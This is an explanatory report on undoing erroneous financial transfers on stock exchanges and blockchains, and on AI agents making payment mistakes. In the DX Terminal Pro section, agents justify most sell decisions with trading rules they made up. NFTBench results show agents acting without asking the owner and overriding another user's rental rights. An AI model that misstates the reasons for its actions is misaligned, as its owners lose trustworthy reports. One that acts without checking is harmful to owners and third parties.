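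Agents can also trade while their owners sleep. US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading late on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets overnight price bands of 20% for most shares, without automatic halts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Discusses SEC Approval of Nasdaq Proposal to Expand Trading* explains that Nasdaq is keeping its existing rules on clearly erroneous trades for the new session. If the usual out-of-hours thresholds apply, an agent could pay $110 for a $100 share without hitting a band, and the exchange could cancel the trade because the price was off by more than 6%, but the owner would probably have to wake up and request the cancellation within half an hour.

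### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, many US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000 because orders reached placeholder quotes at which dealers never expected to trade. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, but only those priced at least 60% away from the reference price. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price was therefore left with the loss.

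Those trades were a tiny part of the day's trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges and FINRA agreed on the cancellations only after the market had closed. Anyone who had bought shares very cheaply and already resold them could have the purchase cancelled and still owe the shares. Later that year the SEC approved changes that gave officers less discretion over which trades to cancel.

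On January 24, 2023, the New York Stock Exchange's main system wrongly recorded that the opening auctions, which set the day's first prices, had already taken place, because staff had left a backup system running overnight. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities began trading without an auction, and trading halts followed in 84 of them. At 9:48 a.m. the exchange announced that its systems were working normally. Its staff discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09, after the deadline for requesting a review of a 9:30 trade had passed.

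In this case the exchange acted on its own initiative and cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities, according to its statement in Markets Media. These trades took place before the price bands arrived, at prices further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed. Trades closer to the reference price stood, even though they also took place without an auction. The exchange later paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed trading losses, and the SEC fined it $9 million.

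### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The error most like an AI agent's came from Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US share trading. Before the market opened on August 1, 2012, Knight had installed new order-routing software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that, after a later change, no longer stopped when an order was complete. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended short positions.

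The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Wizzard Software had risen from $3.50 to $14.76, but most of Knight's trades were too close to normal prices to qualify for cancellation. Knight had to close the unwanted positions by trading in the market. It announced a $440 million loss the next day (Popper, 2012), and the SEC later put the figure at more than $460 million, about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Knight kept the other 93% because it could find buyers and sellers, and the few cancellations did little to help.

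Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, called the episode unacceptable but said clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel had given the market certainty, according to a summary by the law firm CMS (2012). Knight's trading partners had done nothing wrong, and some would already have resold what they bought. Cancelling all 4 million trades would have moved much of Knight's loss onto these partners.

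Knight could have prevented most of the loss. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At Knight's average pace, its positions would have passed that limit in about a second. Since 2010 the SEC has required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. It brought its case against Knight because the firm's controls were inadequate.

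### The day between trade and settlement

US share trades normally settle on the next business day. Cancelling a trade before then is easier because the buyer's money and the seller's shares have not yet changed hands. *The Race to 24-Hour Trading Continues* (2026) describes how the National Securities Clearing Corporation acts as the central counterparty, becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. FINRA's rule also covers errors that last several days, such as trading based on wrong information about a share issue, but officers cannot use that provision to cancel trades that have reached their settlement date.

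The delay does not give a trader the right to back out. Knight was bound by each trade as soon as it took place, and could use the time only to find someone to take the other side.

A decentralised exchange has no such delay. Its smart contracts swap one token for another in a single blockchain transaction, so either both tokens change hands or neither does. This removes the risk that one trader will fail to deliver, but it also leaves no time to cancel a trade before it settles.

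### Slippage limits and a $50 million swap

On many decentralised exchanges, people trade with a pool of two tokens instead of with each other. In a common design, if the pool holds an amount *x* of the token the trader pays in and *y* of the token the trader wants, a trader who pays in *d* receives, before fees,

$$\frac{y\,d}{x+d}$$

Suppose a pool holds $1 million in stablecoins and $1 million worth of another token. An agent that pays in $10,000 gets tokens worth about $9,900, a loss of 1%. If it pays in $50 million, it gets tokens worth only about $980,000, because the pool cannot pay out more than it holds. Traders call this price impact. Knight was able to trade back after its error, but the agent's owner has little hope of doing so. After the swap, anyone can sell the other token to the pool for far more than it is worth, and automated traders will usually take that profit before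 the owner can.

The nearest substitute for a price band is a slippage limit, the minimum return that a trader sets for a swap in case the price moves. If the exchange quotes 1,000 tokens and the trader allows 1% slippage, the swap fails unless it delivers at least 990. But the limit doesn't protect the trader if the quote itself is terrible.

On March 12, 2026, a trader swapped $50.4 million in USDT, a dollar stablecoin, for about $36,000 of the token AAVE, according to yyctrader in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*. The trader placed the order on the website of Aave, a crypto lending service. Aave passed it to CoW Swap, where programs called solvers compete to carry out trades. In DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson*, Aave engineer Martin Grabina says the slippage limit was 1.21%. The limit did not stop the swap because the trader had accepted a quote with a 99% price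 impact and received 0.7% more than that quote.

Aave and CoW Swap disagreed about the cause. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap*, Aave blamed a market with too few AAVE tokens for sale. CoW Swap also blamed an outdated technical limit that had rejected better quotes, and said the best solver had won two auctions but failed to complete the trade. But the best rejected quote was for only about $5 million of AAVE, according to ForkLog, so the trader would still have lost around 90%.

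No one could reverse the swap. AMBCrypto reports that the website had warned the trader about the price, and that Aave planned to return about $600,000 in fees, or just over 1% of the loss. None of these accounts attributes the order to an AI agent, though an agent could make the same mistake if it checked the slippage limit but not the quote.

On a US stock exchange in regular hours, price bands would normally have blocked a trade as far from the market price as the $50 million swap, and traders cannot switch those bands off. An agent's owner can set a similar rule in the wallet, blocking trades too far from an independent market price. That rule would have stopped the swap but let through most of Knight's trades. Only an enforced limit on total trading would have contained Knight's error. Once the trades had gone through, Knight bore nearly all of the loss, even on the stock market.

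## How often blockchain transactions are frozen or undone

People have blocked or reversed blockchain transfers worth billions of dollars, sometimes within an hour, so Marino and Juels's claim that no entity can undo a mistaken transfer is not literally true. People have changed a blockchain's records, had its validators or a small council override the holder's key, asked stablecoin issuers to freeze tokens, and got money back from recipients with or without a court order. But nearly all of these interventions followed large thefts, so they are a poor guide to what an agent's owner could recover after a mistake.

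### Changing the record itself

In August 2010 someone used a bug in Bitcoin's software to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the system is meant to produce no more than 21 million. Developers published corrected software within hours, and miners who installed it built a rival chain without the bad transaction until it overtook the original. They used the same method as the attacker in Nakamoto's formula, but they had most of the network's computing power. This method removes every block in the original chain after the point where the rival chain splits off, so everyone else's payments in those blocks have to be recorded again.

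Ethereum's community used a more selective method in 2016, after the theft from The DAO, an investment fund. According to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a review of such cases by the law firm Travers Smith, the thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million. The fund's code kept the stolen ether in a separate contract for about a month before anyone could withdraw it, which gave people time to debate a response. On July 20, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to software that left the transaction record intact, including the theft, but moved the ether to a new contract where investors could claim their share.

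Everyone who ran a computer on the Ethereum network had to decide whether to install the new software. Some refused, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic. The altered version is now called Ethereum.

Ethereum has not made a similar change since. Some people in the industry called for one after thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The DAO's ether had sat in one place for a month, but Bybit's thieves quickly spread the stolen ether across many addresses and services, so taking it back would have meant undoing trades with people who had no part in the theft.

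### Overriding the holder's key

Smaller groups can act faster. In May 2025 attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, a decentralised exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators listed the attackers' addresses in their own configuration files and ignored any transaction from those addresses. A Sui transaction needs signatures from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with a third of the stake can block it by refusing to sign. The validators froze about $162 million this way, according to Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*. The attackers had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it.

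About a week later, validators with roughly 90% of the stake approved a software change to get the money back. It moved the frozen tokens out of the attackers' addresses without using the attackers' keys.

On April 18, 2026, attackers used a forged message to obtain about $292 million in tokens from Kelp DAO, a crypto investment service, and borrowed ether against them. They moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a layer-2 network that processes transactions itself and records the results on Ethereum.

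Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum through a contract called the Inbox. In an emergency, nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can together replace this contract. According to Arbitrum's own account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced the Inbox with a version that could send a transaction in the name of any address without its signature. The council used this to move the ether from the attackers' address to one that only a further governance decision could unlock, and then restored the original contract. It did all of this in a single Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the temporary function.

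That account dates the action to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 21. But *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026), published on April 21, gives the date as April 20. The likeliest explanation is that the council acted late on April 20 in New York, when it was already April 21 in UTC, the time standard that blockchain records use. That would be two to three days after the theft.

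Returning the ether to the victims proved harder. On April 25, the lending service Aave and four other organisations proposed putting it towards refunds. In a preliminary vote, 90.96% of Arbitrum's token holders, weighted by their tokens, supported this, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But on May 1, lawyers served a restraining notice on behalf of families who hold unpaid US court judgments against North Korea. Unchained puts these judgments at more than $877 million. Investigators had linked the theft to North Korea, and the families argued that the frozen ether was North Korean property and should go to them.

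On May 8 the court let token holders vote on whether to send the ether to an Aave group company, which would have to leave it untouched. In their revised proposal, *[Constitutional] AIP*, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026) noted that the court had not yet decided whether the ether could go to the victims. L2BEAT, which monitors layer-2 networks, said in the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP* that it voted for the transfer partly to end the token holders' direct involvement.

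The council used the same technique after thieves took more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. This time it acted about four hours after the theft began, moving 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, worth about $30 million in total. Binance asked for the funds back a week later and expected the process to take about 49 days, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the proposal had reached a quorum by December 2. Voting was due to close on December 4, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so Binance would get the funds back nearly eight weeks after the theft at the earliest.

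### Bybit's survey of 166 blockchains

Bybit's security laboratory used an AI system to scan the code of 166 blockchains for blacklists, transaction filters and settings that operators could change as needed, and researchers then checked the results by hand (Bybit, 2025). They found that 16 blockchains could freeze funds and another 19 could do so after relatively small changes, together making up 21% of the sample.

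According to Protos, five of the 16 blockchains, including VeChain and Binance's BNB Chain, have a blacklist written into their code. Ten, including Sui, use configuration files, and one uses a smart contract.

VeChain called the survey "factually incorrect" and denied having a built-in freezing function. It said that after a $6.6 million theft in 2019, its community approved a one-time blocklist and the destruction of 727 million tokens. VeChain's validators can reject transactions from a listed address only after a community vote turns on this check, and nobody can seize funds or freeze them alone. But VeChain accepts that the check makes the affected tokens immovable, so the dispute is mostly about what to call it. The vote requirement still matters to a payer who has made a mistake, because the community is unlikely to hold a vote over a small error.

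A search for freezing code also misses some ways people can intervene. Bybit listed Arbitrum among the 19 blockchains that would need changes to freeze funds. Five months later, Arbitrum's council made such a change, used it and removed it in one transaction. Ethereum is on neither list, even though its community intervened in 2016. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) cites L2BEAT's finding that 79 of 83 layer-2 networks give users no time to withdraw before an upgrade takes effect. Whoever controls upgrades on those networks could probably do what Arbitrum's council did.

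A freeze does not always work. Protos reports that a thief was able to move about $3 million out of a frozen address on the Sonic blockchain because the freeze covered only Sonic's own token.

The survey counts the blockchains that could intervene but doesn't measure how often they do. Protos names three freezes on the 16 blockchains, all in response to thefts of millions of dollars. Ethereum alone records more than a million transactions a day, so an ordinary transaction has almost no chance of being affected by such an intervention.

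### Freezes by stablecoin issuers

Major stablecoin contracts usually contain a blacklist and reject transfers from any address the issuer adds to it. Blacklisting was the fastest remedy after the Binance theft. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971 million of its USDT tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later.

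According to Basis Desk, the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic estimated that issuers and Arbitrum's council had stopped about 44% of the $6.43 billion within a week, compared with about 3% after the Bybit theft. Much of the difference is probably because Bybit lost mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. In the Binance case, nobody could freeze the 18,270 stolen bitcoin or the ether held directly on Ethereum either.

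Some issuers can replace frozen tokens. Tether can destroy them and issue new ones to the victim, and Basis Desk estimates that Tether has returned around $1.2 billion from past incidents. Circle's contract has no such function, so Circle could not reissue USDC that the freight company's agent had sent to the wrong address.

Issuers also have considerable discretion. Earlier in 2026, Circle's chief executive said the company would freeze USDC only if a court or law enforcement agency told it to. *Masks Off* (Torpey, 2026) contrasts this with Circle's response to the Binance theft, when it acted within about an hour. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that issuers only sometimes say they need a court order. An owner therefore cannot know in advance whether an issuer will help.

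### What courts can order

Courts can decide who owns frozen money, but they are usually slow. The US Justice Department's task force on scam networks had restrained $938.5 million in cryptocurrency by October 2026 (Stone, 2026, *US Has Restrained $938M in Scam Crypto*). The government has to take a forfeiture case to court before victims get any of it. Americans reported $11.4 billion in losses to crypto fraud in 2025 alone, about 12 times the amount restrained.

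Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions Frozen* (2026) reports that 18 companies, including Circle, must keep the stolen tokens frozen while Binance's court case in Abu Dhabi continues. Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unidentified thieves. It can serve the order over the blockchain and add addresses to the 26,000 already listed, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. An order like this binds exchanges and issuers, but it cannot move bitcoin out of a wallet whose key the thief holds.

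For that reason, victims in the English courts usually trace stolen assets until they reach an exchange or another company that holds its customers' keys. Travers Smith describes an exception. After the $320 million theft from the Wormhole bridge in February 2022, some of the assets ended up in Oasis, a crypto finance application. The High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known flaw in its software to take them back. This worked only because the developer could still control the application where the thief had left the assets.

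### The dispute over emergency powers

Arbitrum's seizure in April divided the crypto industry. The investor Haseeb Qureshi defended it, saying "Decentralization is not a suicide pact" (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026, *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*). Supporters argue that people who can stop a sanctioned government from keeping stolen money should do so. Arbitrum's council also left other users' funds alone and could not decide alone where the seized ether went next.

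Critics worry about whose funds the council will freeze next. Michael Egorov, who founded the decentralised exchange Curve, argued that a blockchain is not neutral infrastructure if a council can freeze anyone on it. A government could order the same nine people to freeze a dissident's money. Robby Greenfield, commenting on *Security Council Emergency Action*, approved of the result but pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and asked what would prevent it from using that power for other purposes.

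Santi (2026) makes a similar complaint about stablecoin issuers in *Crypto*, arguing that their freezes amount to private justice with no judge or deadline. A person whose savings are wrongly frozen may be unable to pay rent, while the issuer keeps earning interest on the money backing the tokens. Travers Smith warns that investigators can mistakenly trace stolen assets to an innocent person's address. That person may then have a claim against whoever received the money.

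Russo proposes setting the rules in advance. A council would publish objective conditions for acting, and token holders would have to approve each action within a fixed period or it would be automatically reversed. US stock exchanges moved toward preset rules after the 2010 flash crash.

Such rules suit thefts better than agents' errors. Investigators can publish evidence that an address belongs to a sanctioned group, but a mistaken payment looks the same on the ledger as one the buyer later regrets. If a council returned money whenever a payer reported a mistake, buyers could keep the goods and get their money back, as some already do with card payments. Developers have proposed tokens whose transfers can be reversed for a set period, but these would face the same problem.

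### A few thousand dollars at the wrong address

Suppose the freight company's agent sends $5,000 in USDC to the wrong address on Arbitrum. The Security Council is very unlikely to help, because its two interventions concerned about $71 million and $30 million in stolen assets. Even if it did, the company would need a vote to get the money back. Under the rules 品傳媒 describes, a proposal needs the backing of at least 1 million ARB, worth about $150,000 in early November, to go to a binding vote. Binance also promised to cover the council and two other organisations against legal claims without any upper limit, which no sensible company would do for $5,000.

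Circle can act on its own, but the company would have to persuade it that the recipient should not have the money. A theft victim can usually point to a police report and a trail of suspicious transfers, but after a mistake the ledger shows only a valid payment to someone who has done nothing wrong. A court order might persuade Circle but could easily cost more than $5,000. The company would probably do better if the address belonged to an exchange, which knows who its customer is and may be willing to pass on a request.

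Even a large and obvious accident may not be undone. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a contract that hundreds of Ethereum wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether that belonged to other people. Nobody had gained from the accident, so restoring the ether would have taken nothing from anyone. A proposed software change, EIP-999, would have restored the ether, but ether holders voted against the proposal in 2018 and Ethereum never adopted it.

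After an ordinary agent error, the owner should expect to recover almost nothing through freezes and seizures. Others froze 44% of the stolen money after one of the largest thefts in history, and much of that has yet to return to Binance. Even if the owner in the earlier example could recover 44% of losses on a blockchain, the expected loss per payment would fall from $1.00 to 56 cents, which is still 2.9 times the 19 cents expected with an undo path.

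If a transaction can't be frozen or undone, the sender has to rely on the recipient to return the money. A supplier that wants more business from the freight company has a good reason to refund an overpayment. Some strangers also return money. In September 2021 the exchange DeversiFi accidentally paid a fee of more than $23 million on a $100,000 transfer, and the miner who received it returned nearly all of it. Two years later the stablecoin company Paxos paid a fee of about $500,000 to move roughly $2,000 of bitcoin, and the mining pool F2Pool refunded it. These cases made the news because they were so extreme, so they are weak evidence of how often people return smaller sums. The mistakes were also obvious, whereas a stranger who receives $5,000 may not know that it was sent by mistake or whom to repay.

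An owner also has to come forward in time. In June 2020 the mining pool Ethermine received a fee of about $2.6 million from a single Ethereum transaction. It waited four days for the sender to get in touch, then shared the money among its miners.

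## What recorded mistakes show

In February 2026, an AI agent and an exchange employee each gave away far more cryptocurrency than intended. The same day, the exchange took back 99.7% of what its employee had given away, but the agent's owner had no way to take back any.

### Lobstar Wilde gives away its whole balance

On February 20 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent also had an account on the social network X. Strangers soon created LOBSTAR, a memecoin (a token that people trade largely as a joke), and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR at a time and giving it to people who begged for money online. On February 22 a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent all the LOBSTAR it had, about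 52.4 million tokens.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained the error in the blog post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool name over the 200-character limit had crashed the agent's session overnight. The software normally saves important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash prevented this, and Pash had to start a new session. The agent read its old conversations and resumed giving tokens away, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens it already held. It bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook its whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

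ForkLog reports another explanation, from a user on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw figure from a data service and sent 52.439 million. Pash's account is more convincing because Pash had access to the agent's records and the account explains why the agent sent its entire balance. If the agent had misread the figure, the amount it sent would have matched its balance only by coincidence.

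Estimates of the loss range from $250,000 in ForkLog's report to $441,000 in SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* and roughly $450,000 in Pash's. All are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes and got only around $40,000, because the sale was large enough to push the price down. The sale proceeds are a better measure of the loss, since Pash, who had paid nothing for the tokens, could hardly have got much more by selling them as quickly.

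The mistake turned out to be profitable. The agent's wallet received a fee whenever anyone traded LOBSTAR, and the story attracted so many traders that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. SolanaFloor reports that some traders wondered whether the incident was a publicity stunt. Blockchain records confirm that the transfer and the sale took place, but they can't show whether the incident was staged. Pash gave a detailed explanation and admitted to running outdated software, but also benefited from the attention.

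If the payment was an accident, it shows a weakness in limiting losses by keeping a small wallet balance. Pash put in $50,000, but anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address, and strangers had increased the amount at risk by doing so. A $500 cap on each transfer would have stopped the payment, provided the wallet enforced the cap and could put a dollar value on an obscure token.

### Bithumb credits 620,000 bitcoins

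The exchange employee worked for Bithumb, in South Korea. On February 6, while entering rewards for a promotion, the employee chose bitcoin as the unit instead of Korean won. A customer due 2,000 won, about $1.40, could receive 2,000 bitcoins. Bithumb credited 620,000 bitcoins in total, worth around $43 billion, according to The Block's *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from 620,000 BTC fat-finger error* (2026).

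Bithumb mistakenly credited customers with more bitcoins than the 40,000 to 50,000 it held. It could do this because customer balances are entries in its own database, as Financial News' *Bithumb’s ‘60 Trillion Won Bitcoin’ Misallocation Incident* (2026) explains. The mistaken credits were never recorded on the Bitcoin blockchain.

Reports differ on how many Bithumb customers received the bitcoins. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, gives 695, while Report.az's *South Korea's Bithumb mistakenly sends 620,000 bitcoins to users* gives 249, with an average of 2,490 bitcoins each. The second figure fits the total of 620,000, whereas 2,000 bitcoins for each of 695 people would come to 1.39 million.

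Bithumb blocked trading and withdrawals from the affected accounts after 35 minutes and removed 618,212 of the bitcoins. By then, according to Asia Business Daily, more than 80 recipients had sold the other 1,788. Their selling briefly pushed the price on Bithumb down by about 15%, which hurt customers who were not involved in the promotion. Bithumb replaced the 1,788 bitcoins from its own holdings and promised 110% of the shortfall to customers who had panicked and sold at low prices. It paid customers about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

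Bithumb also tried to recover the proceeds of the 1,788 bitcoins. It quickly recouped 93%, leaving the equivalent of 125 bitcoins, or about 13 billion won, unrecovered. Recipients had spent about 10 billion won of that on other cryptocurrencies and moved about 3 billion won to personal accounts.

Four recipients refused to pay, and Bithumb sued them in March for a total of about 644 million won (roughly $470,000). That is about 5% of the 13 billion won, so the other recipients had probably returned most of the rest. The Seoul Central District Court ruled for Bithumb in two of the cases on August 26 and 27 and in a third on October 28. All three rulings are now final, according to the Korean news report *빗썸 5억원 손배소 내년 1월 속행⋯오지급 반환소송도 마지막 1심 선고* (박, 2026). The largest case, for about 430 million won, is due for judgment on January 19, 2027, almost a year after the mistake.

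The claims rest on article 741 of South Korea's Civil Act, which requires people to return a gain they had no legal right to if it came at someone else's expense. A lawyer quoted in *빗썸, 비트코인 오지급 반환소송 3연승…남은 5억원 소송도 주목* (홍, 2026) thought Bithumb was likely to win because it had told customers how much the reward would be, so they would have realised they had received too much. Citibank won its appeal in the Revlon case for a similar reason.

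South Korea's financial regulator then inspected the five largest exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them compared their customer ledgers with their actual holdings only once a day. Exchanges must now do this every five minutes and automatically stop transactions if the gap is large. They must also have software that blocks payouts in the wrong unit and a second person who checks each entry.

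### Control of the ledger

The most useful comparison is between the two groups of bitcoins at Bithumb, because the same typing error created both on the same evening. Bithumb could remove the 618,212 bitcoins still in customers' accounts without asking anyone. The other 1,788 had passed to traders who bought them in good faith, so Bithumb needed the sellers' cooperation or a court order to get its money back. The comparison is imperfect because people who rushed to sell may also have been less willing to repay.

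Pash had no control over Solana's ledger, and the recipient of the LOBSTAR tokens sold faster than Bithumb's customers did. Even if both parties had held accounts at one exchange, the recipient would have sold the tokens before an exchange that took 35 minutes to react could stop the sale. Pash learned of the mistake from other people's messages and then had to point it out to the agent.

Bithumb's control of the ledger also made its error possible. On the Bitcoin blockchain, Bithumb could have sent at most the 40,000 to 50,000 bitcoins it held, because the network rejects payments of coins the payer doesn't have. But even 40,000 bitcoins were worth about $2.8 billion, and Bithumb could not have taken them back from the recipients' wallets.

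The two accidents can't show whether agents make worse mistakes than people, because too much else differs. Bithumb is a large company that knew its recipients' names and had promised them a specific amount, while Pash was dealing with a stranger on social media who had asked for a gift. Bitcoin is also much easier to sell than a three-day-old memecoin. But if an agent had entered the wrong unit at Bithumb, the exchange could have removed the credits just as easily.

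### Thousands of agents trading real money

Lobstar Wilde's gift appears to be the only well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent made a mistaken transfer on a live blockchain with no attacker involved. ForkLog also mentions Clawdbot, an AI assistant that lost an entire portfolio after its owner told it to earn $1 million. But the owner had asked it to trade, so the loss could have come from bad investments.

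A trading experiment called DX Terminal Pro provides much more data. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), written by the experiment's organisers, describes how 3,505 agents traded 12 memecoins for 21 days with their owners' real ether. The agents made about 300,000 blockchain transactions. Of those that passed the system's checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9% settled successfully. This figure doesn't measure whether the agents did what their owners wanted. Lobstar Wilde's gift would also count as a success, because the transfer settled.

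The organisers found several faults in tests before the launch. In one, agents justified 57% of their decisions to sell with trading rules they had made up. Another arose because the game regularly eliminated the least valuable token and compensated its holders. The agents' instructions described the token's falling price before the compensation, and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding on could have earned them more. Barton and colleagues fixed this largely by explaining the compensation first.

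Both faults affected many agents at once because all of them used the same model and similar instructions. The live agents also tended to make the same trades at the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, although they could not communicate. Buying a popular token isn't necessarily a mistake, but if this purchase had been one, it would have affected nearly half the owners.

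The agents could swap tokens within set limits, but they could not withdraw funds or use other smart contracts, so none of them could have given its balance to a stranger. This supports setting limits in advance, at least to prevent mistaken transfers, although an agent could still make a bad trade within those limits.

### Error rates in controlled tests

Researchers have measured how often AI models get transactions wrong on private test blockchains, where mistakes cost nothing. In *Intent2Tx*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models requests such as "swap 1,000 USDC for ETH". They ran each model's transaction on a copy of Ethereum and compared its effect with that of a real transaction. The table gives results for four models that were given three similar examples before each request.

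| Model | Transaction went through | Had the intended effect | Went through with a different effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 70.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 69.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 49.2% | 1.3% |

Even the best model achieved the intended effect only about 71% of the time, but most of its failures were transactions that did not go through, which usually cost the owner no more than a network fee. Finality matters for the errors in the last column, where the transaction went through but did the wrong thing. The weakest model has the lowest figure in that column, partly because half of its transactions failed outright. GPT-5.2 produced the most valid transactions of the four models and also the most that did the wrong thing. Without the examples, its figure in that column was 7.7%.

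For the three larger models, these rates are 23 to 47 times the one error in 1,000 payments assumed in the earlier examples. The measured rates probably overstate the danger. An AI model wrote the test requests by working backwards from real transactions, so a request could leave out a detail that the original user knew. The test also had no spending limits or other wallet checks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

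In *EVM-QuestBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 107 tasks, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest total score, passed an average of 35 of the 62 tasks that required a single action and 41 of the 45 that required several. On the longer tasks, the model could see the result of each step and try again, whereas it had only one attempt at a single action. On a real blockchain, a second attempt helps if the network rejected the first, but it doesn't bring back money that the first sent to the wrong address.

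Agents also need to recognise when they should not act. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models on 213 tasks involving NFTs, tokens that each represent a unique item. In one task, the owner wants to give Bob an NFT but keep the $50 in an account attached to it. The agent should withdraw the money first, or stop if the account is locked. In other tasks, it should ask the owner a question.

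The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded on 202 of the 213 tasks. However, ten of the 15 models passed at most three of the ten artificial tasks that required them to ask. In one of these failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave Bob the right to use an NFT without checking for an existing renter, and overwrote that renter's rights.

Wang and colleagues also counted completed transactions that broke a rule of the task, for instance by moving something the owner wanted to keep. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 2.6% of the artificial tasks and 2.2% of those built from real contracts. The worst model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, did it in 20.8% and 6.7%. Some violations did not show up in the final balances, such as when an agent gave someone permission to move a token and later revoked it. Tests that check only the final result, such as Pan and colleagues', can miss these violations.

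In another failure, Mistral Small 4 transferred the correct NFT and then tried to transfer it again. The blockchain rejected the second transfer, but it would have accepted a repeated USDC payment if the wallet held enough USDC.

Software around the model can catch many of these errors. In a separate test by the DX Terminal Pro team, Claude 4 built a correct token swap 87% of the time in May 2025, and Claude 4.6 did so 96% of the time in March 2026. When the team added instructions and checks, the rate rose to 99.9%. That would match the one-in-1,000 error rate in the earlier examples, but only for ordinary swaps. The team doesn't report how many swaps it tested, or how many of the failures would have lost money.

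### The mistakes nobody reports

None of these tests measures the error rate of agents that handle real payments. They cover many kinds of transaction, from simple transfers to lending and NFT rentals, while many real agents buy the same service repeatedly.

News reports can't fill the gap, because they tend to cover mistakes that are large or funny. Lobstar Wilde announced its own mistake to thousands of followers, but the freight company would have little reason to tell anyone about a $90 overpayment, and a company that sells agents might prefer to keep quiet about a larger one.

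Databases of AI incidents depend on the same news reports and can add errors. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, a summary it labels as AI-generated, attributes Lobstar Wilde's mistake to misreading the stranger's request. In Pash's account, the agent understood the request but misread its own balance.

Calculating an error rate also requires a count of all the payments agents make, and nobody knows how many x402 payments come from agents rather than ordinary scripts. Even a high error rate could go unnoticed there because the payments are so small. If agents had made all 109.6 million payments in Visa and Artemis's count, and one in 1,000 had been a mistake, there would have been about 110,000 errors. At an average of 14 cents each, they would have cost the agents' owners about $15,000 in total.

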